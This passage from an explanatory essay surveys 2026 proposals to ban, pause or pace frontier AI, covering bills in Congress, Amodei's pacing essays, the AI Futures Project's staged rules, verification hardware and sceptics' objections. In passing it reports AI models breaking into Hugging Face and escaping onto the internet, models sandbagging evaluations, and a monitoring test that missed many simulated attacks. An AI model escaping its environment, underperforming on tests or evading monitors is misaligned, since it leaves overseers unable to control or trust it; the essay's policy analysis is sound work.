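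Senator Bernie Sanders belongs to the second group. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. On 23 September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department was running and had set rules for it. Companies that wanted to resume development would have a reason to help set up the department and finish the rules.

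Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that do. It does not specify a compute threshold or any equipment for checking what data centres are doing. That may not matter much for American companies, since ordinary investigators and prosecutors could enforce the pause.

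Determining which systems the law forbids would be harder. The summary defines superintelligence to include any system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill also bans "precursor characteristics", and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to deceive humans. Existing models can arguably do that. The department would need tests to show which models were banned, and no device attached to a chip could provide them.

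Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Supporters of deciding first have reason to be suspicious of this condition. An international agreement needs verification, which needs research that hardly anyone is funding. A company that will slow down only when all of this is in place gives up nothing in the meantime.

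Sanders's office made a similar complaint in its 3 September press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and the office wrote that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face. But a company that makes such a promise usually also decides whether the conditions for stopping have been met.

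None of this proves that the companies are stalling. A company that fears losing its lead to a Chinese rival has an honest reason to want an agreement first. To tell the difference, one could check whether it pays for the research it says an agreement depends on.

The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), reported that the Act was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies had endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

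### Cheating, cost and the risk of failure

If nobody can check a rule, some parties may break it and others may never agree to it. A purely American pause avoids part of this problem, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Krueger also accepts that a pause by one country lasts only months or, with luck, a few years. Both therefore want an agreement that includes China, and such an agreement suffers most from the lack of trusted verification.

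MIRI proposes relying on people until better equipment is available. Inspectors would work inside declared data centres, members could demand inspections of suspicious sites at short notice, and chips that nobody could verify would stay off. This should work well for large, known data centres but less well for secret ones. Scher and colleagues think large secret government facilities probably do not exist yet but may appear once governments understand what is at stake, and they see this as another reason to act early. Their plan also requires China and the United States to admit each other's inspectors to some of their most valuable buildings. States have sometimes made arms agreements with weaker checks, but either government could refuse this one before any technical problem arose.

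The harm from restricting AI is a more serious objection for people who doubt that the danger is near. One reader of Krueger's *Stop AI* thought that dismantling the whole compute supply chain could do so much damage that society could no longer advance technologically. MIRI's draft is milder because it would keep chip factories and existing AI services running where inspectors could monitor them. Scher and colleagues still expect it to sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent.

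Besides that figure, a government choosing between a crude stop now and a more precise slowdown in three years needs to know how much danger the three years would add. Suppose they added one percentage point to the chance of extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 80 million lives, so even a very expensive stop could be worthwhile. Someone who thinks the added danger is a thousandth of that, or that a crude stop would not remove it, could reasonably wait for better tools.

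A failed pause could also make the next one harder to achieve. In the discussion of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, its author objects to describing a limited pause as a stop-gap before a global one, because the global pause may never come and the limited one could then be worse than no pause. If a treaty collapsed because one side cheated, politicians would cite the collapse for years as a reason not to try again.

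Supporters of deciding first have less to say in reply to this. They can point out that interest in a slowdown returned even after the labs ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause. But that pause never began, so it doesn't show what would happen if one were abandoned, and no government has yet tried to halt frontier AI development. MIRI's draft tries to make a collapse less sudden by requiring a country that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure that it can't race ahead. A country that had already decided to race might not wait the 12 months.

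## The case for acting in stages and designing along the way

The AI Futures Project thinks governments can act while they are still building tools. In August 2026, a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement asked for tools, the group wrote that the US government could already make American companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". Preparation would still make the slowdown cheaper and more effective, so the group would start with a crude rule and improve it later.

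Anthropic's Dario Amodei also proposes stages, but his start gently and become stricter, while the AI Futures Project would start with a stop and then loosen it. The order affects how likely anyone is to reach the later stages.

### From a full stop to a limit on risk

The group's first rule, the temporary pause, would also cover models that companies use only internally. The group calls the pause a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume, and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

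The government could then let training resume under the compute shares described earlier, with at least 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the shares, but they would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, because the same experiment can do both. The group would therefore make companies publish the results of everything they run on the safety share, and nearly all the code. If a company hid capabilities research there, its competitors could then use work it had paid for.

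Publication could make safety research less useful, because a company might keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments for fear of leaking them. The group doesn't know how much openness is best. It would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, which is small enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would then adjust the publication rules until they worked, and raise the share to 25 per cent. In its forecasts, the group still assumes that the full safety share would help capabilities as much as an extra 5 per cent of compute, so the effective limit on capabilities work would be nearer 10 per cent than 5.

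The government would also measure how capable the companies' internal models were, and change the shares if progress was too fast. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably catch this. Auditors could give a model extra training on AI research tasks, which should reveal hidden abilities, and use AI to search the company's research for evidence of such training.

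Instead of setting compute shares, the government could restrict the models that companies use to automate AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If AI is speeding up research quickly, a nine-month-old model is far behind the newest one and the rule slows progress a lot. If it isn't, the rule slows progress only a little, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is near could accept it too. The rule would also delay the use of models capable enough to sabotage research or pass their own goals to their successors. Auditors would have to judge which uses count as AI research, and a reader who commented on the proposal said it would be hard to tell when a model's training had ended.

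The last rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company is to cause an irreversible AI takeover over a given period, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, the assessors put the risk of going at full speed at 75 per cent and think regulation could cut it to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, each could run a risk of about 1 per cent a month. (Over 18 months, their combined risk would reach about 42 per cent.) The group admits that this level of risk is enormously high, and contrasts it with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that US aviation rules allow.

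Unlike a compute share, a limit on risk would reward a company for choosing safer but less efficient methods. It would also depend on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for low risk estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. In August the group thought this rule was probably ideal, but put it last because it needed the most preparation.

By December, after four more months of work, the group preferred a cruder approach, closer to the start of the sequence it had proposed in August. Eli Lifland, one of the August proposal's writers, wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the group thought it best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. In August the group had disagreed about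 whether to start slowing down aggressively at once. By December it also preferred caps on research compute to risk assessments for the time being.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei would not start by stopping AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which followed the Hugging Face breach, he wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those in the breach could take over the entire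 internet.

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give outsiders, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei wrote that the steps do not have to happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators.

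Agreements between competitors to slow down may break antitrust law, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Even if the companies are sincere, the antitrust problem is a reason for a government to set the limits, since companies legally allowed to agree to slow down could also agree on things that suit them better.

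In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. This limit resembles the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule but is much weaker. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) welcomed two other requests from Amodei: that states remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

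Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason is strong against an American pause but weaker against an international one, which would also restrain authoritarian states if anyone could verify compliance.

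Lifland objected that Amodei seemed to expect the right domestic choices to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A domestic slowdown might provide much of the time needed for safety work if Amodei is right that a year or two is enough. But if Lifland is right, even the best sequence of domestic rules would not provide enough time, and the United States would have to reach an agreement with China before losing its lead.

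### What the companies have done

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the nearest thing the United States has to a first stage. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump in Washington on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

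None of these layers requires a company to slow down. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished.

Some companies have also slowed their own work. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI would pause some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI later stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November the company wrote, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.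 Companies can install both of these useful safeguards without waiting for a new chip design, but OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart its work.

Anthropic's delay was longer and probably mattered less. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress suggests that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay does so little because the company's other research continues. A rule that stopped large training runs but allowed everything else would have the same weakness.

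Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. For the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law, Lifland estimates delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. During each wait, researchers would keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

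These estimates all come from one model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right. If it is roughly right, Amodei's proposed speed limit would provide about a third of the first extra year he said he wanted. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Lifland viewed the 14-day wait more favourably, partly because it gives Anthropic practice. A company that tries it will have to decide which models count as new and which research counts as improving AI, and a regulator enforcing a longer wait would have to decide the same things.

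### Three bills in Congress

The AI Futures Project's claim that a slowdown needs almost no preparation is mainly about enforcement. A reader of the proposal objected that no existing law clearly gives the government the power to impose one. The Defense Production Act, for example, exists to make factories produce more, and courts might reject using it to make data centres do less. Writing a regulation often takes another 12 to 24 months, and the reader expected four to six years between starting work on a new law and having an enforceable rule. Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days and that officials had already restricted AI companies in 2026 without a new law. Both replies assume an emergency, or at least a president who wants to act. Without either, a government that wants to act in stages should start drafting its law early.

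Hashim and colleagues found that the three serious bills before Congress in December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much Congress would decide now.

| Bill | What Congress would decide now | What it would leave for later |
|---|---|---|
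| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations evaluate advanced AI, and the government can block dangerous models | How safe a model has to be, since the bill sets no binding federal standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model | The tests that a model must pass to win approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside companies, and the Commerce Secretary can order emergency halts | The safety standards, and any limits on how fast capabilities or the resources used to develop them may grow |

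FRONTIER began in July as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a version with independent audits, incident reports, stricter duties for larger developers, and uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ from state to state. Trahan's revision keeps stronger state laws in force, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not joined it. A regulator would learn a lot about the companies under the bill, but Congress or the states would still have to decide how safe a model must be.

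MONITOR makes the firmest decision about releases. But a company could use a model to automate its own research for months before releasing it, and approval at release would come too late to affect that. SAFE would have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally as well.

SAFE is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the speed of AI progress. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Congress would not have to choose the numbers. CAISI could start with a limit that auditors can check from company records and move to a finer one once it had the means.

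SAFE would therefore take effect in stages too. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the president signed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. In August the members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. They all want an aggressive slowdown by that point. If the earlier dates are right, the government could stop a company by then but could not yet set its pace. The delay would be much less of a problem if the testing body used it to hire and train its evaluators.

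Progress in Congress has been slow. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and Jacobs's office released its outline only on 19 November.

### Whether early stages lead to later ones

The early stages are most likely to produce people who know how to inspect an AI company. Auditors who had checked a company's compute shares would already know its records and staff when the government asked them to check which models the company's researchers were using. The idea of embedded evaluators has also spread quickly. Amodei proposed them in mid-September, the White House accord called for outside auditors or evaluators two weeks later, and by December SAFE proposed putting government evaluators inside companies by law.

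But voluntary access may not last. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal pointed out that a company can welcome auditors while their findings are harmless and shut them out when they might delay a training run. Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors is too generous, partly because bank examiners have a legal right of entry. The writer Dave Karpf gave another reason in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Evaluators can learn what to look for during a voluntary stage, but a government would have to pass a law to make companies keep giving them access.

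The early stages are much less likely to produce the equipment needed for an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors and the threat of punishment are enough for American companies. For two rival states it wants sturdier hardware, such as devices that monitor the network connections between chips, or changes that would let data centres run models but not train them. The United States could go through every domestic stage without this hardware, so nobody would build it unless a government or donor paid for it separately. The group thinks that without it, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to satisfy the other. The people who want to build tools first are right about this equipment, even if everything else can proceed in stages.

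Another danger is that the first stage satisfies everyone. Sacks's reaction to the accord is one sign of this. Shakeel Hashim described another in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), after Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim found the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might use up Congress's willingness to act, preventing stronger regulation later. Stronger proposals followed within weeks, including Amodei's own five principles and SAFE, but Congress had not passed the weak bill. If it had, and politicians had announced that the problem was solved, it might have been much harder to interest them in a second law a few months later.

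Companies' incentives depend on where the sequence starts. Under a temporary stop, a company can't train new models until auditors can check compute shares, so it wants to reach the next stage and has a reason to open its records, lend engineers and pay for equipment. Under a voluntary accord, the next stage brings more restrictions, so a company that helps develop better monitoring makes its own position worse. The AI Futures Project's order is therefore more likely to produce the tools needed for later stages, but it begins with the measure that Trump and Amodei both oppose. The accord showed that Amodei's order is easier to start, but it is also easier to abandon.

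A government that starts with mild rules could reduce this problem by writing the next step into the first law. Amodei's waiting period would let an agency lengthen the wait without going back to Congress, and SAFE would let the testing body impose limits on growth, but neither proposal would require action. A law could instead lengthen the waiting period automatically each year unless the regulator certified that a better check was working, which would give companies a reason to help build one.

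## The case against building the tools until the need is shown

A law that tightened automatically every year would alarm people who think nobody has shown a need to restrict AI, because the restriction would grow without anyone having to justify it again. Some of these sceptics object only to slowing AI down and could accept research on meters and inspections. Others think the equipment would itself be harmful, or that having it would tempt governments to use it.

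### Whether the danger is real enough

Equipment for restricting AI is a waste of money if nobody ever has a good reason to use it. Koopman and Frazier (2026), of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, wrote in a newspaper column that the people warning about AI had been "wrong six times over" and that there was no reason to start taking them seriously. A run of false alarms is a fair reason to discount the next warning from the same people, but it is weaker evidence about AI systems that did not exist when they gave the earlier warnings.

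In 2023 two researchers, Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose, gave more detailed reasons for optimism. One of the best-known arguments for catastrophe held that human values are too complicated to specify for a machine. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 already seemed to follow most nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Belrose argued that engineers have an advantage over parents because they can read and change every connection inside an AI model. Training adjusts those connections to improve the model's score, and Belrose expected this to remove a secret plan to harm people because the plan wouldn't improve the score. A commenter replied that many tasks reward planning, that a very good planner might come to value power, and that a model could behave well in training and differently elsewhere.

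The Hugging Face breach changed some minds, including Amodei's, but a sceptic can treat it as a security failure that OpenAI has since repaired. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke in, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. But Axios also describes a test in which Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in all ten runs, and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the result doesn't show how often models misbehave, but it does suggest that companies can't yet rely on noticing when they do.

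Doubts about the danger are a strong reason not to impose a slowdown, but a much weaker reason not to fund research. Someone who puts the chance of ever needing the tools at one in a hundred could still approve tens of millions of dollars for a test cluster. The doubts weigh more against redesigning chips than against research, because a new chip design is expensive and hard to adapt to a different rule.

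### Controls that outlast their purpose

Barnett was mainly worried that a pause might never end. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed end date. Some past moratoriums were short, such as the one on recombinant DNA research in 1974. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty banning them five years later. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government imposed a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear power plants.

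Barnett expected governments to extend an AI pause by default. If they waited for developers to prove that their systems were safe, they might wait for decades, because a model could hide its intentions even under close examination. Meanwhile, computing power would keep improving. Once the pause ended, developers could use all of it at once, and capabilities might jump almost overnight. A government that foresaw this might prolong the pause to avoid it.

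The German case is good evidence that a temporary decision can become permanent, though Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and a later government had only postponed the closures. The case gives little support to the claim that having a tool leads a government to use it, because Germany needed no new equipment to find its reactors.

The chip designer Nvidia is a closer example. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The requirement is meant to catch smugglers and may well be justified. Still, the tool went from optional to compulsory for these customers in about a year, and by then it covered more than 100,000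 chips.

A sceptic might even want the tools for slowing AI to stay crude. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, discusses a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would stop the construction of data centres. He expects moderates in both parties to reject it. Congress has a strong reason to refuse as long as slowing AI is this disruptive. Equipment that could halt frontier training but leave chatbots running would make a slowdown much less disruptive, and therefore easier to impose on weak evidence. The objection applies to design work itself, because a tested prototype already makes a mistaken slowdown easier to impose.

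Supporters of building first reply that a frightened government may act anyway, and that sceptics would then much prefer a precise tool to a ban on data centres. The risk of such a ban and the risk that precise tools lead to a needless slowdown are both real, and their relative size depends on how governments behave in a panic. Suppose precise tools raise the chance of a needless slowdown by two percentage points and lower the chance of a panicky ban by five. Someone who thinks the two equally harmful should want the tools, but not someone who thinks the slowdown would be three times as harmful because a country can tolerate a mild restriction for much longer than a ruinous one. One of Barnett's critics added that safety research might fail, and that by then it would be too late to build a stop button.

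Lawmakers could reduce the danger by giving every control an end date, although the German moratorium had one too. Sastry and colleagues also recommend periodically revisiting the list of controlled technologies.

### Nvidia and the switch inside the chip

Some equipment could do harm just by being installed. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, argued that a control for disabling chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's chips run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in data centres. If one control could switch them all off, an attacker would have to break only that control, and the owners could not remove a flaw built into the hardware.

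He also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in it that could have let outsiders tamper with the system.

Nvidia had a commercial motive for its argument, because it had customers in more than one country to reassure. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that a Chinese regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its AI chips. The motive does not make it wrong, and part of the argument applies even to a control that every buyer knows about.

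In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would need a valid licence to run. According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist, but engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. A licence can be a single point of failure even though it is not a secret backdoor. If the licensing system broke down and the chips stopped, every business that relied on them would be cut off. If the chips kept running, a cheat would only have to cause a breakdown. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from any controls. That would protect the CT scanner but not a hospital that rents AI from a large data centre.

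Reber's argument is strong against installing such a switch, but weak against research or a meter on a data centre's power supply, which can't turn anything off. Reber himself approved of monitoring software that works with the user's knowledge and consent. If anything, the Clipper Chip is a reason to start designing early and to pay outsiders to attack the design before a government depends on it.

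Nvidia has since moved a long way towards tracking its chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but its announcement about Fleet Intelligence, less than three weeks later, fits his account.

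By then Congress was putting heavy pressure on Nvidia over smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he added that no company could stop smuggling alone and that industry and government had to work together (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

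The episode is a reason to be careful when an industry calls a control infeasible before anyone has tested it. It does not show that the harder tools would work, because reporting a chip's location is much easier than working out what job it is running.

### Secrets, surveillance and power

Sastry and colleagues support compute governance but disagree widely among themselves about which of its tools, if any, would be desirable. They warn that it could threaten personal privacy and leak sensitive commercial and strategic information. A device that can distinguish training from inference might reveal how a company trains its models, which would be valuable information for its rivals. In a rented data centre, it might expose the work of customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

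They would therefore use compute controls only for risks that justify acting before harm occurs. By that test, a government should not use compute controls against, for example, ordinary copyright violations, which courts can deal with afterwards. They also want substantive and procedural safeguards on every control.

Like most verification tools, designs that protect secrets exist mostly on paper. Sastry and colleagues list "privacy-preserving workload monitoring" among their proposals, but in 2024 they were still calling for research on such methods. A device of this kind could check a job against the rule inside the data centre and send the inspector only the result. A company has good reason to refuse to install one until somebody has tested a working version. But that is also a reason to fund the design work, since Sastry and colleagues think subtle details of design could determine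 whether a policy does more good than harm.

Engineering can do less about concentrated power. Whoever issues licences for chips can decide who gets to build AI, and might favour allies or punish critics. Sastry and colleagues describe a scheme that would put risky training runs under the control of several parties. This could stop one official from acting alone, but not several who agreed. The objection also applies to design work, at least when researchers publish it, because an authoritarian government could copy a good monitoring system and use it on its own people.

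Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. He calculated in 2023 that it might eventually be possible to train AI as capable as a human with about 10²⁴ operations, which then cost around $1 million. MIRI's draft treaty later set its limit at the same number. If many people could afford such a training run, governments would have to watch far more than a few large data centres, and perhaps stop researchers from publishing better algorithms. They would have to do this everywhere, because a country that abandoned the pause could become immensely rich. Barnett noted that governments had failed to get rid of tax havens, where the rewards for defecting are much smaller.

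A commenter accepted that link but concluded that people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before they accepted a police state. If so, Barnett's argument shows that a very long pause would collapse, which is a serious problem but a different one from a police state. Barnett agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he did not think the evidence came close to showing that a catastrophe was imminent.

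### The damage a pause could do

Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would make AI more dangerous. Safety researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no general system to study, and in Belrose's view their theories from those years were misleading. A pause would also drive some developers underground or to countries with looser rules, and the least cautious would be the most likely to do so.

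Better chips could make the end of a pause especially risky. Belrose cited an estimate that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, which would multiply it by 16 over ten years. If a government lifted a pause all at once, developers could use the whole increase immediately, and researchers would have little time to find and correct problems in the much stronger models that followed.

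The objection about weak models has lost some force now that, as Amodei argues, researchers can learn a great deal from current ones. The objection about chips assumes the pause would end suddenly, but a government that could measure and limit training precisely could raise the limit in small steps. Belrose doubted that governments would follow such a careful schedule, and even a gradual release would leave developers with better hardware than they would otherwise have had at that stage. These are reasons not to pause, but they don't justify leaving the measuring equipment unbuilt, since a sceptic who expects a pause anyway should want a safe way out of it.

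Leicht's case depends more on politics. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Progress still depends on scarce chips, which slows it down and confines it to large companies that governments can monitor. Several private firms lead the field, rather than one monopolist or a government, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause could put all of this at risk, and Leicht would rather not rely on a second attempt at building advanced AI going as well.

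Leicht concedes that an enforceable international pause is not impossible, but he expects Congress to pass a domestic ban instead and promise to deal with other countries later. A domestic ban would attract people who are worried about jobs, electricity or the power of technology companies, and many of them don't care whether China stops too. It would also give politicians a victory before the presidential primaries, while a treaty would take much longer. Leicht considers this kind of pause both the most likely and the worst, because money, chips and researchers would then gather in a country that hasn't paused.

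A supporter of a pause published a point-by-point reply, arguing that the favourable conditions Leicht describes matter little if the race ends in human extinction, and that a pause is meant to gain time, not to start again and hope for better luck. The supporter expected national security officials to oppose a purely American pause, and the president to veto it or negotiate an international one instead. Leicht agreed that the point about gaining time was fair. But he doubted that the AI industry's finances would survive a pause, and thought developers might turn to methods that depend less on a visible supply chain. He also thought it very risky to count on officials being strong enough to delay a ban for years but too weak to block it.

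Leicht would start with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protections, then build up independent auditing, and finally write narrow rules for whatever problems the auditors find. His critic asked what would happen if the auditors found a system too dangerous to continue. Leicht has no answer yet, because he leaves the narrow rules unspecified. A rule that stopped such a system worldwide would need verification.

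Leicht's main worry also gives some support to the case for building first. If Congress might ban data centres years before anyone could check compliance with a treaty, working on verification now would shorten that dangerous gap. It would not help with the diplomacy, which Leicht considers at least as hard.

### What Trump has accepted and refused

President Trump rejected the industry leaders' call for a slowdown in September, saying that "we can put up guardrails" but that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). He added that "whoever wins AI wins".

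In November Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that it was unclear what level of safeguards he had in mind.

Ten days later Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "any form of globalist regulation". "Robust" would mean he was rejecting strong laws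 at home as well, while "globalist" would mean he was mainly rejecting international control, which is where verification matters most. Either version would still allow the voluntary accord he signed with AI companies in September.

His administration does restrict compute to keep it from China. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain American licences. The rule is meant to stop China from using American-designed chips in other countries. Officials who enforce such rules need to know where chips are and who is using them. Whatever the government thinks about slowing AI, it therefore has a reason to build some of the tools that sceptics would not build.

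Trump also seems to expect that people will be able to stop a dangerous machine when one appears. "We'll have a little gear. Boom," he said. Axios, which quotes the remark, points out that no such device exists, because the strongest AI systems run on many computers at once. Someone would first have to build a way to stop them.

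## What could be enforced today, and what still has to be built

People already have something like Trump's "little gear" for an AI system that runs only in known data centres, because they can cut the power. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call that kind of shutdown relatively straightforward. They are much less hopeful about a system that has spread to personal computers, and do not know whether anyone could shut it down. (Barnett here is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Matthew Barnett who argued against a pause.)

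Cutting the power to a data center stops all the work in it. Most proposals for pacing AI would stop only some of that work, and much of the equipment needed to do this still has to be built.

### Switching everything off

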